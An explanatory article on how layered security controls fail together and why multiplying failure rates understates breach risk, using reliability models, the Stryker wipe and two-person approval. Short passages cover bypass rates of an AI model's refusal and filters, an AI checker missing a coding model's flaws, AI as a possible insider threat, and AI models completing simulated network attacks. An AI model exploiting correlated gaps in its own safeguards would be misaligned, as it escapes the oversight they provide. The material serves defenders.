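# Bayesian networks and correlated control failure in cyber risk estimation

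## Why multiplying failure probabilities needs independence

Cyber risk estimates often combine the failure probabilities of several layers of defense. A company might protect valuable files with a login check on staff accounts, a firewall around the servers that hold the files, and a cap on how much data can leave those servers. An attacker must beat all three to steal the files. The security team estimates that each defense fails in 10% of attack campaigns, multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.1, and reports a 0.1% chance of breach per campaign. This calculation is correct if the defenses fail independently. If they don't, the chance of breach could be as high as 10%, even though each defense still fails in only 10% of campaigns.

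A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, and a layer is one of several controls that must all fail before the attacker reaches the goal. The 10% for each layer is its marginal failure probability, the chance that it fails averaged over all the circumstances of an attack, such as the attacker's skill and whether the attack comes on a staffed weekday or a holiday weekend. The breach figure is a joint failure probability, the chance that all the layers fail in the same attack. To calculate the joint probability from the marginal ones, the team needs conditional probabilities. The conditional probability P(B | A), read "the probability of B given A", is the chance of B counting only the cases in which A has happened. If A and B are the failures of two layers, the layers are independent when P(B | A) = P(B), meaning that the failure of the first doesn't change the probability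 that the second fails.

These probabilities must all refer to the same unit, such as one campaign or one year. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing at least once in a year, the product is again 0.1%, but it is now the chance that all three fail at some time during the year. That is different from the chance of a breach, because the login check might fail in March and the data cap in October. Converting a per-campaign probability to a yearly one takes a separate step. With 20 campaigns a year and a 0.1% chance of breach in each, the yearly chance of breach is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, assuming the campaigns are independent of each other.

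The firewall is an inner layer, so campaigns that the login check stops never reach it. Its marginal failure probability still has to include how it would have performed against them. A failure rate taken from real intrusions covers only attackers who got past the login check, so it is a conditional probability and may be much higher than the marginal one.

The chain rule connects these quantities and holds for any events whatever. Writing F1, F2 and F3 for the failures of the three layers:

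P(F1 and F2 and F3) = P(F1) × P(F2 | F1) × P(F3 | F1 and F2)

Suppose the login check fails in 10% of campaigns, the firewall fails in 40% of the campaigns in which the login check fails, and the data cap fails in 70% of the campaigns in which both fail. The joint failure probability is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 2.8%. The product rule, P(F1) × P(F2) × P(F3), gives the correct joint probability when each of these conditional probabilities equals the corresponding marginal one, as it does under independence. Here all three marginals can still be 10%, in which case the product rule gives 0.1%. The overstatement factor is the joint failure probability divided by the product of the marginals, and it measures how far the product rule overstates the strength of the defenses. It is 1 under independence and 28 in this example.

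Three layers can be independent in every pair without being independent as a group. Suppose all three fail together in 1% of campaigns, exactly one fails in 27% (9% for each), and none fails in the remaining 72%. Each layer then fails in 10% of campaigns and each pair in 1%, as the product rule predicts. A team that tested the layers two at a time would find no dependence, but the breach probability is 1%, ten times the product of the three marginals.

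Multiplication remains the usual starting point, and some published models of attacks apply it to the successive steps of an intrusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies it to the safeguards around an AI assistant. The model refuses 60% of a certain kind of malicious prompt, an input filter catches 70%, and an output filter catches 50%. If the three fail independently, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of these prompts get through. The rates are illustrative, and the book warns that the independence assumption can fail, for instance when a second model from the same family checks the first.

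### What the separate failure rates leave open

The marginals alone do restrict the joint failure probability, though loosely. All three layers cannot fail together more often than the most reliable of them fails at all, which puts the ceiling for the company at 10%. At the other extreme the three sets of failures could fall in entirely different campaigns, 10% in each, and then no campaign gets through. In general, for n layers with marginals p1 to pn:

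max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p1, …, pn)

These are the Fréchet bounds. Maurice Fréchet showed in 1935 that nobody can tighten them without information about how the events depend on each other. The Sandia National Laboratories report *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) recommends that risk analysts use such bounds when they cannot justify assuming independence.

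For the company, the bounds run from 0 to 10%, so the overstatement factor can be anywhere from 0 to 100. The maximum factor rises sharply as individual controls improve, so product-rule estimates can be furthest off for the companies with the best controls. The AI assistant's three safeguards have miss rates of 40%, 30% and 50%, which give a product of 6%, a worst case of 30% and a maximum factor of 5. For three layers that each fail in 1% of campaigns, the product is one in a million and the worst case is one in a hundred, so the factor can reach 10,000.

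Knowing only the direction of the dependence narrows the range. If the failure of one layer can only make the others more likely to fail, the product becomes the lower bound, and the company's range shrinks to between 0.1% and 10%. The team's reported figure is then the most favorable one possible. Ferson and colleagues observe that engineered components often come from a single vendor or share an inspection and repair history, and may then be closer to perfect dependence than to independence. They also note that two redundant safety systems may fail together less often than independence implies when one always activates first and wears out from use. Software controls do not wear out like this, but a company could get a similar effect by choosing a second control that is strong against the attacks that beat the first.

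### The exact formula for two layers

For two layers, a single extra number closes the gap between the marginals and the joint failure probability. Picture a log of 1,000 campaigns with one column for each layer, holding a 1 where the layer failed and a 0 where it held. Let ρ be the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns. The average of the first column is p1 and its variance is p1(1 − p1), and likewise for the second. The average of the row-by-row product of the columns is the share of campaigns in which both layers failed. Putting these into the definition of correlation gives

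ρ = (P(both fail) − p1p2) / √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

and rearranging it gives

P(both fail) = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

With p1 = p2 = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027. Both layers therefore fail in 3.7% of campaigns, whereas the product rule gives 1%. In the log, each column has 100 ones, and 37 rows have a one in both columns.

The same correlation causes a larger error as the layers improve. When two layers each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, assuming independence overstates their combined protection by a factor of 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. With ρ at 0.3, that factor is 3.7 when p is 0.1 and 30.7 when p is 0.01.

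| Each layer fails in | Product rule | Both fail, ρ = 0.3 | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of campaigns | 4% | 8.8% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 6.7 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 |

The reason is easiest to see in the conditional probability, which for equal layers is p + ρ(1 − p). Once the first layer has failed, the second fails at least 30% of the time, however small p is. Halving p for both layers therefore roughly halves the joint failure probability, where the product rule promises to quarter it. (Nothing guarantees that ρ stays put while a company improves its controls; it has to measure that too.)

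The probabilities of two events limit how strongly they can be correlated, so ρ cannot always take every value from −1 to 1. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, take events with probabilities of 30% and 20% and set ρ to −1. The formula then returns an impossible joint probability of −0.123, because the Fréchet bounds confine ρ for these events to between −0.327 and 0.763. The upper limit matters more in security. If one layer fails in 10% of campaigns and another in 1%, the largest possible ρ is about 0.30. At that value, the stronger layer fails only when the weaker one also fails, so the weaker layer adds no protection. An analyst who reads 0.30 as a modest correlation would miss that the layers are as dependent as their failure rates allow.

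With three layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the probability that all the layers fail together. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) constructs two cases with three events of probability 50% each and the same correlation, 0.08, between every pair. All three events occur together 4% of the time in one case and 27% in the other, while the product rule gives 12.5%. So a joint probability can fall below the product even when every pair is positively correlated. Li also derives the exact range of joint probabilities that the pairwise figures allow. For the company's three layers, with ρ = 0.3 between each pair, the range is 0 to 3.7%, and the overstatement factor is between 0 and 37. To narrow the range further, the team would need evidence about all three layers in the same campaigns, or a model of what makes them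 fail.

### When all must fail and when any may fail

The discussion so far covers layered controls, which must all fail for an attacker to succeed. Companies also have controls side by side. For example, an attacker may get in through either the email system or a remote-access server, and needs only one of them to fail. Here positive dependence helps the defender, because failures occur together in the same campaigns more often, leaving more campaigns with no failures.

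Li illustrates both effects with AI systems that first classify network traffic and then identify the variant of an attack. Errors at the two stages had an average correlation of about 0.3. With a 5% failure rate at each stage, this correlation lowers the chance that at least one stage fails by 15%, from 9.75% under independence to 8.3%. It also multiplies the chance that both fail by 6.7, from 0.25% to 1.67%. The second comparison is only a calculation, since Li did not test a system with redundant stages, and errors in classifying traffic are quite different from firewall failures. But the two effects run in opposite directions regardless of the data. Li proves this for any number of events under a condition called association, which is stronger than positive correlation between each pair. It requires that any two measures that never fall as more controls fail are not negatively correlated.

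Ignoring dependence can cause a much larger error when an attacker must get past every layer than when any one entry point is enough. If three entry points each fail in 10% of campaigns, assuming independence gives a 27.1% chance that at least one fails. The true probability can range from 10% to 30%, so the analyst overstates the risk by a factor of at most 2.7. For three layers with the same failure rates, ignoring dependence can understate the risk by a factor of 100.

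Real systems combine the two arrangements, and the reduction in risk from correlation between routes seldom offsets the increase from correlation between layers. Consider two routes to the same files, each protected by two layers that each fail in 10% of campaigns. If all failures are independent, the chance of breach is 1.99%. If the layers on each route have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 but the routes remain independent, it rises to 7.3%. Dependence between the routes can lower that figure, but even if both routes are always breached in the same campaigns, the chance of breach is 3.7%, nearly double the original estimate.

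### Layered defense at AI developers

These distinctions matter for the companies that build the most capable AI models, which rely on layers of security controls to protect unusually valuable assets. The main asset is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on these companies' security, also counts algorithmic secrets, such as the training methods in research code, among the assets to protect. It warns that an AI model working inside the company could become an insider threat.

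The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Foundational Security Practices* (2024) lists defense in depth first among its security principles and defines it as "multiple layers of security controls" arranged so that the failure of one control, or of one set of controls, does not compromise the system. The Forum's executive director repeated the recommendation to a US House subcommittee in June 2026. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), counts defense-in-depth architectures among the controls that are foundational to all cybersecurity and important for advanced AI.

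Read strictly, the phrase about a set of controls rules out any single fault that takes down every layer at once, but it allows a weaker and probably more common kind of dependence, in which the failure of one layer makes the others more likely to fail. If a developer's firewall settings, data cap and staff accounts all rely on the same login system, the developer nominally has three controls. Whether it has more than one set, in the Forum's sense, depends on what an intruder can do with a single stolen administrator login.

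## How security controls come to fail together

An intruder with one stolen administrator login may be able to open the firewall, raise the data cap and create new staff accounts. This is possible only because all three controls accept the same login. Reliability engineers would call the theft the root cause, meaning the basic reason for the failure, and the shared login the coupling factor, meaning the feature that exposes several components to that cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, a manual for classifying failures at power plants, notes that measures against root causes make each component more reliable but do not necessarily reduce the share of failures that have a common cause. For example, training staff to spot phishing emails makes theft of the login rarer, but each successful theft still opens all three controls.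 Giving each control its own administrators, with their own logins, would remove the coupling factor.

### Five kinds of dependence

Two controls may need the same component to work. Two pumps on one electricity supply, for example, both stop when the power fails and can run again when it returns. Many security controls depend in this way on an identity provider, the system that checks who a user is and issues the login tokens that other systems accept. If the identity provider goes down, a control that responds by refusing everyone halts the company's work but keeps attackers out, while one that admits everyone has failed. An intruder taking over the identity provider is worse than an outage, because the controls keep running normally and accept the intruder's tokens.

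Controls with no connection to each other can still contain the same flaw. Two copies of one product have the same bugs, and two different products may have a part in common. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes two separate reactor cooling systems whose pumps both tripped during tests because a Teflon disc in each was inadequate. Similarly, two rival firewall vendors may build the same open-source library into their products. A shared flaw has to be repaired in each control separately, whereas restoring a shared power supply brings back both controls at once.

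In a cascade, the failure of one control disables the next. The manual's example is a valve that fails to open on a pump's intake line. The pump starts without enough water and may suffer damage that remains after someone repairs the valve. Similarly, an attacker who gets through a firewall may reach the server that enforces the data cap and switch off the cap, which then stays off even after someone fixes the firewall.

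People, procedures and configuration tools can also carry an error from one control to another. At one nuclear plant, a cooling-water pump overheated because someone had misaligned it with its motor. Eleven days later a second pump overheated for the same reason. The manual lists the case under shared maintenance staff. An engineer on a security team who misunderstands a policy may write the same wrong rule into the firewall and the data cap, and a tool that manages both can spread the mistake in seconds. The two controls can break at different times and still fail together if both are broken during the same attack, which is likely if a wrong rule goes unnoticed for months.

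Finally, controls may rely on the same information. Suppose two detectors read the same server logs, and in 5% of campaigns the logs never arrive, perhaps because the attacker turned logging off. When the logs do arrive, each detector independently misses 10% of campaigns. Each detector's marginal failure probability is then 14.5%, so the product rule gives a 2.1% chance that both miss a campaign. The actual chance is 5.95%, which gives an overstatement factor of 2.8. A third detector on the same logs lowers the joint failure probability only to 5.1%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%. An average detector that watches network traffic could reduce joint failures more than several excellent ones that read the same logs.

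### Common cause, common mode and correlation

The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines common cause failures as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. It defines common mode failures as failures of different items in the same manner. These can have different causes. Two firewalls that both let a forbidden connection through have failed in the same mode, even if one had a wrong rule and the other a software bug. If an intruder uses one stolen login to open a firewall and delete a detector's records, the failures have one cause and two modes.

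Rausand and Lundteigen observe in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that, after almost five decades of analysis, engineers have no generally accepted definition of common cause failure. They treat common mode failures as a subcategory of common cause failures, as does a set of definitions from the UK's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS). Definitions differ on whether to count cases in which the shared cause is the failure of another component. The definition behind the nuclear manual excludes them, because analysts are supposed to model that component separately. Under that definition, an identity provider outage that stops two controls is not a common cause failure. A cyber risk analyst who borrows a common-cause rate from engineering therefore has to check what it covers. The analyst counts the same risk twice if the rate and a separate entry in the model both include identity provider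 failures, and omits it if neither does.

Correlation is calculated from failure records and does not identify a mechanism. If a firewall failure makes a data cap failure more likely, then by the rules of probability a data cap failure also makes it more likely that the firewall has failed. The records alone therefore cannot show which control caused the other to fail, or whether something else caused both failures. If a company tests its controls hard in some months and barely at all in others, the failures it discovers will rise and fall together even if the controls are independent. Conversely, two firewalls with the same undiscovered flaw may show no correlation for years, until an attacker finds it.

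Failures can also correlate without any component breaking, because some situations are hard for both controls. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, works this out for an AI model that writes software and a second model that checks it. Let b be the chance that the first model introduces a flaw in a given task, and t the chance that the second misses the flaw. Both vary from task to task. If the models err independently within each task, then across all tasks

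P(a flaw gets through) = average b × average t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when b and t tend to be high in the same tasks. Suppose a fifth of tasks are hard, and that b and t are both 40% in those tasks and 2.5% in the rest. Each averages 10%, but flaws get through in 3.25% of tasks, more than three times the 1% that the product rule gives. Security analysis needs a broad definition of common cause that includes conditions, such as hard tasks, that only make each control more likely to fail. Skilled attackers have a similar effect. Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a particular pair of code-writing model and checker, so the same checker may be independent of one model and correlated with another.

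### Two firewalls from one maker

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes a conditioning event, which makes a component more likely to fail, from a trigger event, which sets off the failure. For example, a company might have two firewalls from the same maker, one at the edge of its network and another in front of its file servers. If the maker made a programming error, that error is the conditioning event, and it may cause no harm for years. The trigger is an attack that exploits the error. An attacker who has used it on the outer firewall can try it again on the inner one.

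The flaw affects both firewalls and any other product that contains the same code. The login check is safe unless the firewall gives the attacker a way to reach it. A flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the firewall can disable it entirely. One that only lets a single kind of traffic past inspection weakens the firewall, but it still blocks the other traffic it is meant to block.

To test for this, the company can run the same attacks against each firewall separately and count how many get past both. It should also compare the two products' software components and versions. Neither step can rule out a flaw that nobody has discovered, so a clean result is weak evidence of independence. Buying the second firewall from another maker removes some of the overlap, but the two products may still contain the same library, and the same staff may still write both sets of rules. Ghanem makes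 the related point that AI models from different vendors typically learn from overlapping public data.

### An endpoint agent with control over every machine

Companies install agents, small programs with extensive privileges, on laptops and servers to detect attacks or enforce security settings. Agents need these privileges to work, but anyone who takes over their central console can use those privileges too. Microsoft's *How InfoSec Security Controls Create Vulnerability* gives the example of a vulnerability scanner that uses a "god account" with administrator rights on every machine in the network, so an attacker who takes over that account can get into all of them.

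An attack on the medical technology company Stryker on March 11, 2026 had this structure. According to Stryker (2026), the attacker used Microsoft Intune, the company's device management software, to wipe laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* relays an unnamed source's report that the attacker erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours after taking over an administrator account and creating another with the highest level of access. Intune manages devices and enforces their settings rather than looking for attacks as a typical security agent does, but an attacker who controls the console is just as dangerous in either case.

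Security controls can fail together when an intruder takes over the management console, or an account that can send it commands. The takeover exposes every control that runs on the managed machines, such as disk encryption, local firewalls and locally stored logs. The intruder may be able to either disable these controls or quietly weaken them. Stryker at first reported no malware, but its *Customer Updates* (2026) later disclosed that the attacker had used a malicious file to run commands that hid the activity. A company can test its exposure by giving a tester one console account and a few isolated machines. The tester tries to switch off the controls on those machines, and the company checks whether a log outside the console's reach records the attempt.

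### Two-person approval through one login system

A week after the Stryker attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) advised organizations to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. Intune already had this feature. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains that administrators cannot approve their own requests and that the approver must belong to a designated group of accounts. Both accounts belong to the same tenant, the company's own area of Microsoft's cloud.

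The system checks for two accounts, however, and cannot verify that two people are using them. Recast Software, which sells device management tools, points out that a global administrator, the most powerful kind of account in a tenant, can create a second administrator account, add it to the approver group and use it to approve the request. The attacker at Stryker reportedly had a global administrator account, so two-person approval might not have stopped the wipe.

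Both approvals can fail together here if an intruder takes over an account that can create or control other accounts. The second approval adds almost no protection against that intruder, though it still works against a lone dishonest employee with ordinary administrator rights or an outsider who has stolen one ordinary account. The appropriate test is to give one tester a global administrator account and see whether that person, with no help, can get the wipe of a test device approved. Commvault's *Multi-Person Authorization to Minimize Insider Threat* describes a partial remedy in the company's data protection software, where new approvers must wait 24 hours before they can approve anything. The delay helps if somebody notices the new account during that day, and the organization using the control can test whether anyone does.

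The approvers' workstations may also be managed centrally. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn in *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter on practice at Google, that an attacker who can compromise one such workstation may be able to compromise several or all of them. For very risky operations, they suggest that the person making the request also confirm it on a phone with tighter security. This protects against widespread compromise of the workstations but not against a dishonest employee, who would confirm the request. A second person's approval covers that threat, so they recommend using both. An attacker who takes over the identity provider could still defeat both controls if the provider can create new accounts and enroll new phones.

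### Two clouds with one set of administrator credentials

A company stores its files with one cloud provider and its backups with another, so that neither provider can lose both. If the same administrator credentials open both clouds, someone who steals them can compromise both at once, changing whatever those administrators can change, including access rules, backups and logs. Using two providers still fully protects the company against a fire or an outage at one of them. Microsoft also distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, and argues that the usual ways of choosing controls work well against accidents but that an active adversary requires different thinking.

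If the company's two clouds share an administrator password, no network diagram will show it. To check, the company can give a tester the administrator credentials for the first cloud and ask them to try to delete a test backup in the second. It can also revoke the credentials in the first cloud and check whether they still work in the second.

Stryker's experience suggests that separate clouds can contain an attack. The company reported that its services on Amazon's and Google's clouds were unaffected. One of the Amazon-hosted services used Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, for logins, but Stryker said this component was outside the path of the attack. Sharing a product is therefore not enough to let an attack spread between two systems, because the attacker also needs an account with permission to do damage in both.

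### Listing what each control trusts

A control trusts anything that could defeat it by failing or by falling into an attacker's hands. To find shared dependencies, a team lists what each control trusts and looks for entries that appear more than once. The list should cover how administrators log in, where software updates come from, what sets the rules, and what information the control acts on. Rausand and Lundteigen add several others from engineering, including maintenance staff, procedures and physical location. For the company with a login check, a firewall and a data cap, a first list might look like this:

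| What the control trusts | Login check | Firewall | Data cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator logins | Identity provider | Identity provider | Local accounts |
| Software updates | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
| Source of settings | Identity team | Configuration tool | Configuration tool |
| Information | Device records | Network traffic | Firewall logs |

The identity provider and the configuration tool each appear twice. The data cap also relies on the firewall's logs, so an attacker who controls the firewall may be able to hide outgoing data from the cap. Its local accounts seem to make it independent of the identity provider.

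The next step is to list what each entry trusts. If administrators of the configuration tool log in through the identity provider, an intruder who controls the identity provider can change the data cap's settings. Microsoft calls this repeated analysis recursive threat modeling, reasoning that controls are themselves systems with their own risks. It mentions easily missed entries, such as the servers that hold login scripts and the network printers from which computers download drivers. Different teams may patch the scanner, back it up and manage the computers used to reach it, so no single team is likely to know the full list. Analysts can stop following a branch when they reach an entry already on the list or a supplier they cannot inspect.

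For each repeated entry, the team then works out what event would make it fail, which controls that event would reach, and whether it would disable or only weaken them. The team can check the answer with a test on harmless targets. The list will miss links that nobody has recorded, including reused passwords and libraries hidden inside products with different names, and it goes out of date as the network changes. Penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, can reveal some of these links, and the team should add any they find to the list.

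## Attackers as a cause of joint failure

Even if no two controls trust the same thing, the layers can still fail together because the same attacker faces all of them in each campaign. A skilled attacker is more likely than an unskilled one to beat the login check, and the same is true of the firewall and the data cap. Skill is a common cause that makes every layer more likely to fail without connecting the layers to each other. It is hidden because the company seldom knows how skilled an attacker is.

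Suppose ordinary attackers run 95% of campaigns and beat each of the company's three layers with probability 5%. Skilled attackers run the other 5% and beat each layer with probability 80%. The layers share nothing, so against any given attacker they fail independently. Each layer's marginal failure probability is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 8.75%, and the product rule gives 0.0875³, or 0.067%. The correct calculation multiplies within each group of attackers and then averages over the groups:

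P(all three fail) = 0.95 × 0.05³ + 0.05 × 0.8³ = 2.6%

The overstatement factor is large, about 38, because each layer that fails raises the probability that the attacker is skilled. Skilled attackers run 5% of all campaigns, but 46% of those that beat one layer and 93% of those that beat two. The second layer therefore fails in 39% of the campaigns that beat the first, and the third fails in 75% of those that beat the first two.

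Skilled attackers carry out more than 99% of the breaches in this example, and this affects which upgrades are worth paying for. A fourth layer of the same quality would only cut the chance of breach from 2.6% to 2.0%, while the product rule predicts a cut of more than 90%. Suppose instead that the company can choose between two upgrades to the data cap. The first stops every ordinary attacker and reduces the cap's marginal failure probability from 8.75% to 4%. The second halves a skilled attacker's chance of beating the cap, from 80% to 40%, which reduces the marginal probability only to 6.75%. The first would look better in a test against typical attacks, but it leaves the chance of breach at 2.6%, while the second cuts it to 1.3%.

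The company will not know the share of skilled attackers exactly, and the answer is sensitive to it:

| Skilled share of campaigns | Each layer fails in | Product rule | All three fail | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.0125% | 0.0125% | 1 |
| 1% | 5.75% | 0.019% | 0.52% | 28 |
| 5% | 8.75% | 0.067% | 2.6% | 38 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 0.20% | 5.1% | 26 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 7.7% | 25.6% | 3.3 |
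| 100% | 80% | 51.2% | 51.2% | 1 |

Unless skilled attackers are very rare, the chance of breach is about half their share of all attackers. The overstatement factor is 1 at both ends of the table because the attackers there are all alike, so the failure of one layer gives no information about who is attacking. A low factor therefore doesn't mean the system is safe, since the chance of breach is about one half when every attacker is skilled.

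### Eckhardt and Lee's model of coincident errors

The mathematics comes from research on software for uses such as flight control. Engineers hoped to make such software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that even independently written versions would tend to fail together because some inputs are harder to handle than others. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of all potential programmers whose version would fail on input x.

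To apply the model to security, put attackers in place of inputs and layers in place of program versions. Let θ be the probability that a given attacker beats a layer. Two similar but unconnected layers both fail against that attacker with probability θ². Averaging over all attackers, with E[ ] for the average, gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

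The first term is the probability that the product rule predicts. A variance cannot be negative, so two similar layers fail together at least that often, with equality only if every attacker has the same chance of beating a layer. For the company, the first term is 0.77% and the variance adds 2.67%, so two layers both fail in 3.4% of campaigns. Dividing the variance by E[θ](1 − E[θ]) gives the correlation between the two layers' failures, which is 0.33 even though the layers have no direct connection. With n layers, the joint failure probability is E[θⁿ], which is also at least (E[θ])ⁿ.

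Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%. They conclude that anyone who assumes independence is implicitly assuming that θ is constant, which they think is unlikely in most applications.

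Eckhardt and Lee also warn against assuming that rare failures are independent. In one hypothetical case, every programmer gets the right answer on about 99% of inputs, and only 10% of programmers get the hardest inputs wrong. An average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Voting among five versions reduces the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, whereas it would reduce it by more than five if failures were independent. The formula implies that two such versions fail on the same input about 145 times as often as the product rule predicts. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies in practice and chose these figures for illustration. The corresponding case in security is a company that almost all attackers fail to breach, but that faces a few attackers who are much better than the rest.

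### Layers with different weaknesses

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own θ:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

This formula has the same form as Ghanem's for an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. Here the covariance can also be negative, if attackers who do well against layer A tend to do badly against layer B.

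Suppose half of all campaigns rely on deceiving staff and half on exploiting software flaws. The login check fails in 30% of deception campaigns and 2% of software campaigns, while the firewall fails in 2% of deception campaigns and 30% of software campaigns. Each layer therefore fails in 16% of all campaigns, so the product rule gives a 2.6% chance that both fail. Both fail in only 0.6% of campaigns, because every attacker has to beat a layer that is strong against their method. If both layers had the login check's weaknesses, they would fail together in 4.5% of campaigns.

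Littlewood and Miller also found a condition under which mixing methods cannot make joint failure more likely. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θAθB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. So if two layers of type A would fail together as often as two of type B, a mixed pair fails together no more often than two layers of the same type.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applied these results to computer security. If designers only separate two layers, using different machines and staff, the layers' failures will at best be independent. Usually they will be positively correlated, because the same attacks reach both layers. Using different methods in each layer can make joint failure less likely than it would be under independence. The most ambitious approach, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, makes each layer especially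 strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others.

Littlewood and Strigini's main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, where θA and θB are the probabilities that each detector misses a given attack. The two detectors that miss the fewest attacks individually may not be the best pair, because the covariance also matters. In some software experiments, it was much larger than the product term. Nobody can measure θ for every possible attack, so they recommend measuring how often each detector misses each type of attack. This helps even if the company knows nothing about dependence within a type, because the Fréchet bounds then apply to each type separately. If the detectors had the failure rates of the login check and firewall above, at most 2% of attacks could get past both. The overall averages alone would allow up to 16%. At the time, most published tests reported only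 overall averages.

Attackers who are good at both deception and exploitation can undo much of the benefit. Suppose 5% of campaigns come from these all-round attackers, who beat each layer with probability 80%, and deceivers and exploiters split the rest equally. Each layer now fails in 19.2% of campaigns, and both fail in 3.8%, close to the 3.7% that the product rule gives. A team that measured the correlation would conclude that the layers were independent, even though the all-round attackers beat both layers in 64% of their campaigns and account for 85% of the joint failures. The correlation is near zero only because the negative dependence from the specialists offsets the positive dependence from the all-round attackers, so it would not stay there if the mix of attackers changed.

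### Lohn's model of blocking and delaying defenses

Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, models two ways for layers to stop attackers. In a blockade, the defender wants every attacker to fail against at least one layer. With N attackers and n layers that each fail with probability p, all independent, the chance that somebody gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

If p is 10%, three layers keep this chance at 1% against 10 attackers, and four layers do so against 100. Lohn finds it comforting that the number of layers needed grows much more slowly than the number of attackers, but this depends on the layers failing independently. In the example with 5% skilled attackers, the company would need about ten extra layers to offset a tenfold increase in attackers, because each extra layer stops only a fifth of the skilled ones.

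To account for dependence, Lohn multiplies pⁿ by a factor f for every layer after the first, and acknowledges that a constant f is a simplification. In the example, f would be 4.5 for the second layer and 8.6 for the third. Using 4.5 for both layers gives an overstatement factor of 20, about half the true 38. An analyst who estimates f from pairs of layers could therefore badly underestimate the chance of breach.

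Attackers can resemble each other too, for instance because they share tools, so that a defense which stops one stops many. Lohn represents this with a second factor, g, applied once for every attacker after the first:

L = 1 − gᴺ⁻¹(1 − fⁿ⁻¹pⁿ)ᴺ

He concludes that similarity among attackers helps the defender much more than similarity among defenses hurts. Similarity among attackers does help, for the same reason that correlation between entry points helps a defender who loses if any one of them fails. The comparison of sizes is less certain, because with 100 attackers and three layers, the formula applies g 99 times and f only twice. The two factors also have very different limits. If each layer fails with probability 10%, f can be as high as 10, while g cannot exceed about 1.001 when the layers are independent. Setting g to 1.01 in that case produces a negative probability.

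Comparing the extremes avoids this problem. If everything is independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 attackers succeeds is 9.5%. If the attackers all succeed or fail together, it falls to 0.1%. If instead the three layers always fail together, it rises to almost 100%. Either kind of correlation can greatly change the risk, so a defender needs evidence about both before concluding that the risk is low.

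In the delay strategy, the defender expects attackers to break layers and tries to find and expel them before they break every layer. Attackers break layers at a steady rate, while defenders find and repair more layers per day when more are broken. The number of broken layers levels off at the time a defender takes to detect and repair a break, divided by the time an attacker takes to find and break a layer. If these times are 30 days and 3 days, the number levels off at ten, so the company needs more than ten layers.

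Attackers who cover their tracks are harder to stop, because defenders can no longer detect them at layers they have already beaten. If defenders are equally likely to notice an intruder at any moment and take d days on average, an attacker who spends t days on each of n layers has a chance of e^(−nt/d) of finishing unnoticed. In this model, skill helps attackers by making them faster. With ten layers and defenders who need ten days on average, attackers who spend five days on each layer finish unnoticed only 0.7% of the time, while those who spend half a day succeed 61% of the time. If 5% of attackers are that fast and the rest take five days, the overall chance is 3.7%, more than four times the result of putting the average attacker's time into the formula.

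### AI models as attackers

Testers can now observe how an attack's success depends on the attacker's capability by running AI models of different strength against the same network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for this purpose. One, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

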